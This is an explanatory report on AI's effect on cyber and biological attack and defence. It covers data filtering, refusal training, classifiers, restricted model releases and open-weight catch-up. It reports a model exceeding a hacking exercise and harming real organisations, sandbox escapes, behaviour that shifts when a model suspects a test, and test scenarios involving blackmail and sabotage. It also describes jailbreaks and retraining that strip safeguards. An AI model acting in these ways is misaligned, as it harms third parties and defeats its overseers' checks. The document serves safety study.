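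A year later, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same point about real companies, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon argues that an attacking program can easily tell whether it has broken in, and loses little if it fails. A defending program has no clear signal of success, and its mistakes can shut down the company it is protecting. Some directors, he wrote, would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence. A person therefore has to approve the defending program's actions, which slows it down.

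### Breaking into a well-protected network

Much newer models have had far more success against a network that nobody was watching. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that examines advanced AI models. Zero Energy is a simulated network for a fictional company with valuable research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find.

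OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its quickest run took five hours and cost about $50. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its simulations.

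Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic security controls but no staff to notice an intruder and respond. It also had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if they had already got through the outer defences, although they still had no passwords. The institute nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

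Twelve successes in twelve attempts make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time against Zero Energy. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve attempts were against the same one. The two experiments also differ too much to show that attackers have overtaken defenders since 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took about 60 times as long as a whole match in the contest, and no AI system was defending Zero Energy.

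Unlike the biology trials, this test did not compare people with and without AI, but such a comparison was hardly necessary because the models worked without human help. A novice who could not break into such a network alone would gain roughly the model's own chance of success. In the biology trial, the novice had to understand the model's advice and then carry it out by hand. AI can therefore help unskilled members of the malicious minority a great deal in computer security but only modestly in biology, even if the models know both subjects equally well.

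### Why the balance differs from task to task

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found no consensus on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security, though many people believe attackers do. He collected nine arguments for each side, considered how AI might affect each one, and concluded that computer security is too varied for one answer.

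Some of the arguments seem contradictory because they apply to attackers with different aims. Attackers must get through every layer of a defence, which favours the defender, but they need only one success, which favours the attacker. If a company has five layers of security and an attacker has an even chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through all five is about 3 per cent. A spy who needs one particular company's secrets will probably fail, but a criminal who will rob any company can try a hundred like this and have a 96 per cent chance of getting into at least one. At $168 an attempt, trying all hundred would cost $16,800.

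In the same example, a moderate improvement at each layer can have a large overall effect. If AI raises the chance of getting through each of the five layers from 50 to 80 per cent, the chance of getting through all of them rises from 3 to 33 per cent.

The experiments left out some of the advantages on Lohn's list. Defenders can watch their own networks, arrange them as they like, and recover from an attack, and they benefit from the time an attack takes. Nobody was watching Zero Energy's network, and recovery did not affect the result. In an ordinary company, 15 hours might be long enough for someone to notice the intruder and disconnect it, though the test cannot show whether anyone would. The contest did not let attackers choose their victims or their timing, but it did include one of their most important advantages on Lohn's list, which is that the defence has to be reliable.

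Finding flaws can help either attackers or defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On the easy challenges, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard ones, the rates were 39 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

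So far, software makers have been using AI to find and fix flaws on a large scale. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI lets people do this faster than ever. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October 2026 alone. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

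Less reassuring evidence came three weeks later, when Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently against organisations that had neglected ordinary precautions, but they were not exploiting any new kind of weakness. AI seems to be helping the best defenders and hurting the worst, a difference that a single measure of the balance between attack and defence would hide.

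In computer security, the evidence supports one part of the harm–benefit asymmetry. An AI attacker can fail many times and still succeed, while an AI defender can do serious damage with one mistake. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that AI increases the power to harm more than the power to protect, because nobody has tested current models on both sides of a realistic network for long enough. An easy attack is also not necessarily a very harmful one. Taking over a company's computers, even on every attempt, falls far short of Ultimate Harm. Lohn notes that many scholars consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, though an attack on a power grid or water supply could be much worse.

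### Why biology may favour attackers for longer

Biology fits the asymmetry differently. In the laboratory trial, about 19 out of 20 novices could not complete even the harmless core tasks, so the trial does not support the claim that biological weapons are easy to make. The stronger argument for worrying about biology is that a successful attack would be hard to stop.

A software maker can often send a fix to millions of machines within days at almost no cost, but a vaccine takes far longer. Regulators first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine that had passed large trials about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally quick. A computer worm can also spread while defenders are working, but they can disconnect the infected machines, wipe them and restore the data, whereas they cannot bring back people killed by a disease.

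Defenders also gain less from searching for dangers in advance in biology than in software. A software company that uses AI to attack its own product can keep each flaw it finds secret until it has a fix. A biologist who discovers how to make a virus more lethal may have no countermeasure to release with the warning, and the discovery could help an attacker. Giving defenders early access to a model should therefore produce results sooner in software than in biology.

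The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some hospital equipment and industrial machinery runs for decades without updates, and known flaws can remain unpatched for years. Some biological defences, such as better ventilation and screening DNA orders, do not depend on developing a vaccine. If governments invested heavily in such defences, attackers could lose their advantage in biology much sooner.

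Until then, the main protection against novices may be their lack of laboratory skill. But Hong and colleagues caution that their estimate may not apply to AI connected to tools that automate laboratory procedures. If machines could reliably carry out a model's instructions, a user's lack of skill would matter as little as it did in the attack on Zero Energy, but developing and distributing a vaccine could still take most of a year.

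## Experiments comparing trained refusal with missing knowledge

A developer can train an AI model to withhold advice that would help an attacker, or try to stop the model from learning the relevant facts. Researchers have tried both methods, mostly on small models, and tested how well the results survive tampering.

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it gains most of its knowledge by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples and ratings to turn it into an assistant that answers most questions and declines some. Developers have mostly shaped models' values in post-training, after the model has acquired any dangerous knowledge. Keeping that knowledge out means changing the pretraining text.

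### Teaching a model how to behave

Developers often start from a written description of the behaviour they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, the document is about 20,000 words long and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the model imitates examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning uses ratings of the model's own answers, as in RLHF. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new constitution as a move from a simple list of principles towards teaching the model how to think.

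There is some evidence that training a model on examples of good behaviour works better when the examples include ethical reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. It took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

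The most efficient training material was a set of conversations, hardly resembling the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate to roughly 1 per cent, whereas examples resembling the test took 85 million tokens to do as well. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. This is encouraging because no developer can foresee every situation a model will encounter.

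Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, which would still be alarming outside a test. A related method from Anthropic, model spec midtraining, uses such documents to teach a model its principles and the reasons for them before post-training begins. Kutasov and colleagues add that training on scenarios close to a test can improve the score without improving behaviour in general, which makes the remaining problems harder to find. Their tests concerned misconduct that the model started by itself, so they do not show how well it would refuse a user determined to get help with a poisoning.

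Developers can start shaping values even earlier. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. They then tested the models on over 4,000 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. For some of the questions, they had added documents about similar situations to the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

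| What the model read in pretraining | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus about 1% on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text, plus about 1% on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore helped much more than removing bad ones. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the examples only in the last tenth of the base model's training, so a developer would not have to retrain from scratch. The benefit also survived post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned answer 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the examples lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability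 by at most 4 percentage points. However, picking the better of two answers is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and a model that does the first may not do the second.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Tice and colleagues took their ordinary model from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to build models with little knowledge of biological threats. O'Brien's team measured that knowledge with questions about related but fairly harmless facts of virology and laboratory technique, because testing for real weapons knowledge would have been dangerous.

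O'Brien and colleagues' filter set aside every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, such as "pathogen". The strict version removed all these documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the documents set aside from the last part of the training data and put back the ones that looked harmless. Every model, filtered or unfiltered, was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

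The original multiple-choice test was an awkward measure of missing knowledge, because always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, when random guessing should give 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the four options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their scores on unrelated subjects, common sense and reading were not noticeably lower.

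O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's processing of a dangerous topic. Circuit breaking is the closest thing in the experiment to trained refusal, though it disrupts the model's ability to use its knowledge, which trained refusal leaves intact. The two safeguards worked about equally well as long as nobody altered the models.

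The two kinds of safeguard differed much more in tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives when someone retrains or edits the model. Anyone with modest resources can undo refusal training in an open-weight model. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards could withstand. Retraining for harmless purposes also weakened circuit breaking, but not filtering, so a company that adapted an open-weight model for its own business could damage circuit breaking by accident.

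Ten thousand training steps used 300 million tokens, only about 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this amount of training is small and place more hope in the difficulty of finding suitable text. Their material and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

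That hope is reasonable for novices. An attacker who can recognise and collect the missing biology probably needs the model less than one who can't, so filtering protects best against the people who would gain most from the model's help. It protects much less against a state laboratory or an expert who publishes a retrained copy for others to use.

Anthropic's own attempt had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model trained on the remaining data answered 30.8 per cent of a set of dangerous questions correctly, compared with 33.7 per cent for an unfiltered model and 25 per cent for guessing. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 per cent reduction because the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to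 5.8. Filtering did not significantly reduce the model's other abilities. The experiment did not include retraining.

Adding a second classifier to the filter, one that had scored best on artificial test documents, left the model with slightly more weapons knowledge than no filtering did. Real web pages evidently differ from these documents, so good results on samples are a poor guide to how well a filter will work. O'Brien and colleagues may have got a larger effect partly because they deliberately erred toward removing too much.

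### More precise methods

Removing whole documents is crude because dangerous sentences and useful chemistry can appear in the same document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Because their models had only 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few for dangerous capabilities, they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology.

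After token filtering, the largest model was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams. They knew slightly less about biology, but their knowledge of subjects further from medicine was unaffected.

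Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge after training. Restoring the largest model's medical performance took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning. Developers can apply unlearning to an existing model, but it seems to hide knowledge more than destroy it.

Missing knowledge and trained refusal can work together in one model. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions, and those with token filtering did so twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining ordinary requests more often. Models with document filtering had trouble telling health questions from ordinary ones. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a model like this can refuse a whole subject but would struggle to judge which questions within it are dangerous.

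Filtering also applies to every user, so a vaccine researcher gets a model with the same gaps as a terrorist does. A developer could train a separate model for each group, but that is too expensive for large models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper method called GRAM, which adds a small group of artificial neurons, a module, for each dangerous subject. Training on virology text mainly changes the virology module and leaves the rest of the network mostly or entirely unchanged. The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

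Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining. When they used an unlearning method for comparison, retraining restored almost all of the lost knowledge. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run produces sixteen versions of the model. GRAM also beat filtering when half the training data had no labels, which is useful because nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

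GRAM would let developers restrict access to single subjects instead of whole models. A biosecurity laboratory could have a version with the virology module, while the public version would lack it. A thief who copied the laboratory's version would still get the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any of its products and may never do so. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous, and some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking looks difficult to separate, since people who repair software need to find the same flaws as people who break into it.

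### Whether filtering works for larger models

None of these models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and the leading AI systems are far more capable. The trend with size seems encouraging at first, because Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues (who tested models of up to 5 billion parameters), and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering held larger models back more than smaller ones.

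But they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the subjects that had been filtered out. An attacker cares about how much help he gets, not how much more an unfiltered version would have given him. Even if filtering removes most of what a larger model could have learned about viruses, that model may still contain more information about them than a small unfiltered one.

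Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences and can help biologists predict the effects of mutations. These models could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and developers usually publish their parameters. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. As the models grew, their predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved equally. For the largest model, most of the loss from filtering was in one family of viruses, the retroviruses, and for several other families it was close to zero.

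Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. It cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 even for the largest. The proteins came from a public database, so suitable data was not hard to find. Filtering alone is therefore a weak safeguard for specialised biology models. *Deep Ignorance* was about written knowledge, so Maiwald and colleagues do not contradict it, but they show how much its result may depend on the missing text being scarce.

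Rathi and Radford also caution that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, so filtering could become less effective again beyond a certain model size. Large models may also lose more from a broad filter than small ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models can learn something useful even from very noisy text. That study is about filters for quality, not safety, but it suggests that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which caused no apparent loss, might cause some in a larger model.

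### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model that has never read a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract and hardly at all without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with either one. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstracts.

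O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model would add little. This is convincing for single facts, but less so for a long project in which a capable model reads hundreds of papers, finds two that disagree and works out what to try next. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to do that, but current systems routinely search the web and read documents. How much the missing knowledge matters depends on how much of it the model can find or work out again.

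### Harms that nobody listed

A developer can filter only the subjects they think of. Many harmful acts also require no special knowledge. A model that can write a polite letter can write a blackmail letter, and no filter could remove one ability without removing the other.

Filtering seems to work for biology, but other researchers had disappointing results with abusive language. Models trained without abusive text were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost anything. The results of Tice and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Removing discussion of AI made misaligned choices less common, but examples of good behaviour reduced them far more.

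Value-shaping also lets a model consider context. The model can tell a nurse how an infection spreads through a hospital, and refuse the same explanation to a man who has just said he wants to infect the patients. Good values may not stop the model from answering him if he lies about his reasons, but removing the knowledge would also prevent it from helping the nurse.

Value-shaping has its biggest advantage in dealing with misalignment. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. No user had asked for this.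 With less knowledge of hacking, the model might have done less damage, but it would also have been useless for the exercise. Its readiness to go beyond its instructions was what needed to change.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests, Mythos 5.2 was less inclined than an earlier version to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. The newer model is also better at finding software flaws, so the improvement did not come from a loss of ability. But many things change between versions of a model, and the tests do not show which was responsible.

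Mythos 5.2 was also more likely to suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The share was 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. Anthropic did little or nothing to estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

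A model's suspicion that it is being tested could hide much of its misbehaviour. In a made-up example, a model misuses the sandbox in 3 per cent of scenarios overall, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43 per cent of scenarios, it misbehaves in about 5.3 per cent of the rest, but if it suspects one in 95 per cent, it misbehaves in 60 per cent of the rest. The 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from the audit, not the sandbox tests, so it does not show which case is closer to the truth.

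### Filters around a hosted model

A third layer of protection is a filter outside the model, usually a separate classifier that scans the user's messages, the model's answers, or both. The developer can update it within days when someone finds a way around it.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic developed with the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In tests, it was 96 per cent accurate at classifying conversations as likely or unlikely to cause harm. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the classifier would still need supervision. If it misclassified 4 per cent of harmless conversations about nuclear matters, it would flag 40,000 in every million, most of them presumably from students and engineers.

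Leading models now depend heavily on such filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to the public, while only vetted users have direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and computer security. Anthropic judged that Mythos could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable therefore contains the same knowledge, and only its refusals and filters keep users from reaching it. Anthropic accepts that the filters will also block some harmless requests.

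Such a filter works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Anthropic noted in July 2026 that guardrails for such models are very difficult to apply, that their use is very difficult to monitor, and that developers cannot withdraw them after release. Of the three safeguards, only missing knowledge has resisted retraining for long, and only in small models and where the missing text was hard to get.

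For a hosted model, filtering the training data could make the outer filter more effective. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the dangerous knowledge would have to reason through the problem at length. A classifier that read this reasoning would have much more evidence than a short question and a fluent answer provide, and attackers would find it harder to disguise what they were doing.

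## What restricted releases and open models have shown in use

Refusals and filters protect a hosted model only until someone publishes an equally capable one. In 2026, the restricted release of a model unusually good at hacking showed roughly how long that can take and what defenders can do in the meantime.

### A model reserved for defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

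According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported a step up from earlier models.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and an attacker needs both. An attacker who notices that a program copies too much data into a small area of memory must still work out which data would make the program run the attacker's instructions. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

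Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations that used it, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, so these organisations were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

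Defenders can repair most flaws without writing a working attack, so they lose less when the public is denied the model that is best at writing exploits than when it is denied the one that is best at finding flaws. They still lose something, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms elsewhere.

### What defenders did with the time

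Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The table covers the flaws the company or its checkers rated as serious.

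| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview suspected a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| People had checked the suspicion | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had repaired it | 75 |

(The 530 include about 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked it to.)

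Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had been repaired. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Several maintainers also told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code were faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws.

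The table covers only the first six weeks of a lead that lasted about five months, so maintainers must have repaired many more flaws before it ended. But they had not finished by then, since the Linux developers made their thousand or more repairs in October, after an openly available model had caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

A repair also protects only the people who install it. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) describes a laboratory test by the Dutch cybersecurity agency in which an AI hacking tool took over a server running an outdated version of GitLab, a program for managing code. The attack took 35 minutes and cost €2. Restricting the newest models would not have protected that server.

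Installing repairs has become a large job. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, mention that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws Mythos had found. By 13 November, more than 100,000 flaws had been published in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The increase is probably less serious than it sounds, because a recount cited by Lichtenberg (2026), in *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'*, found that flaws needing urgent repair had not become much more common.

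Hendrix and Faler also connect the rush to patch with a week of failures in November at Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies. The official explanations only partly fit this account. According to Lichtenberg, Microsoft blamed a bug from a July update and Apple blamed a faulty internal update, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the grounding of flights on routine maintenance by a contractor who was replacing copper cables. The two update failures resemble those in the hacking contest, where more than half of the AI defenders that repaired something failed to keep their services running.

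Mythos Preview had a cleaner success with HAWK, which nobody needed to patch. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that would stay secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

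Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no one. If a criminal had found the same attack years after banks and governments adopted the scheme, he could have profited from it until they replaced the scheme. Removing the model's ability to break cryptography would have left the weakness for someone else to find. The case therefore supports giving defenders such an ability early rather than removing it, at least when they can test a design before anyone depends on it. Defenders have no such opportunity with pathogens, because people cannot replace their bodies when a researcher finds a weakness in them.

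### From selected users to the public

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools eventually. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

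One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The safeguards must have been somewhat closer to ready than the earlier statement suggests, because government and private testers had spent the previous weeks trying to break them.

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards send certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies.

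This arrangement combines parts of both remedies. A user whose request looks dangerous gets a less capable model, and everybody else gets the full one. False alarms should also do less harm, since a student with an innocent question about viruses still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. But the protection depends on recognising the dangerous request, and someone who can disguise it gets the stronger model's help.

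The public release lasted three days. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government seemed to be worried about a jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same without a jailbreak, and that a standard this strict would stop nearly all new releases.

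Only Anthropic's side of this dispute is public in any detail, and the company had an interest in making the jailbreak look harmless. Its example still shows why filtering is difficult. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so a filter that blocked every request to find them would defeat one of the model's main purposes.

Anthropic suspects that no company can prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make broad ones hard to find and to notice quickly when someone finds one. For this purpose it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which reduces their privacy somewhat. The suspension was temporary, and later versions of Fable went on general release. Whether or not the government's reasons were good, the episode showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, which nobody can do with an open-weight model.

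### How quickly open-weight models caught up

Most of the best models are still closed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that the top eight models on one leaderboard in October were all closed, but that open ones trailed by only a few months. According to researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China's enthusiasm for open-weight models is helping it catch up with the United States.

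AISI has measured the lag in hacking more precisely. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it compared two open-weight models from China with earlier closed ones. One set of tests had 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. The other included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

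| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long simulated attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That range excludes the last row, where DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was not among the best when it was released. So open-weight models were closer to the leading models in single skills than in long attacks, though AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking and behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

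In July, the two agencies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the most recent leading models. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Because the later steps are harder, the step counts understate the gap.

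None of these models matched Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its figures could not predict how soon one would. One did within weeks, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprinted WIRED article, Z.ai at first gave the model only to trusted partners, much as Anthropic had done. By early September, anyone could download it.

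Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The main comparison comes from Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), in which GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

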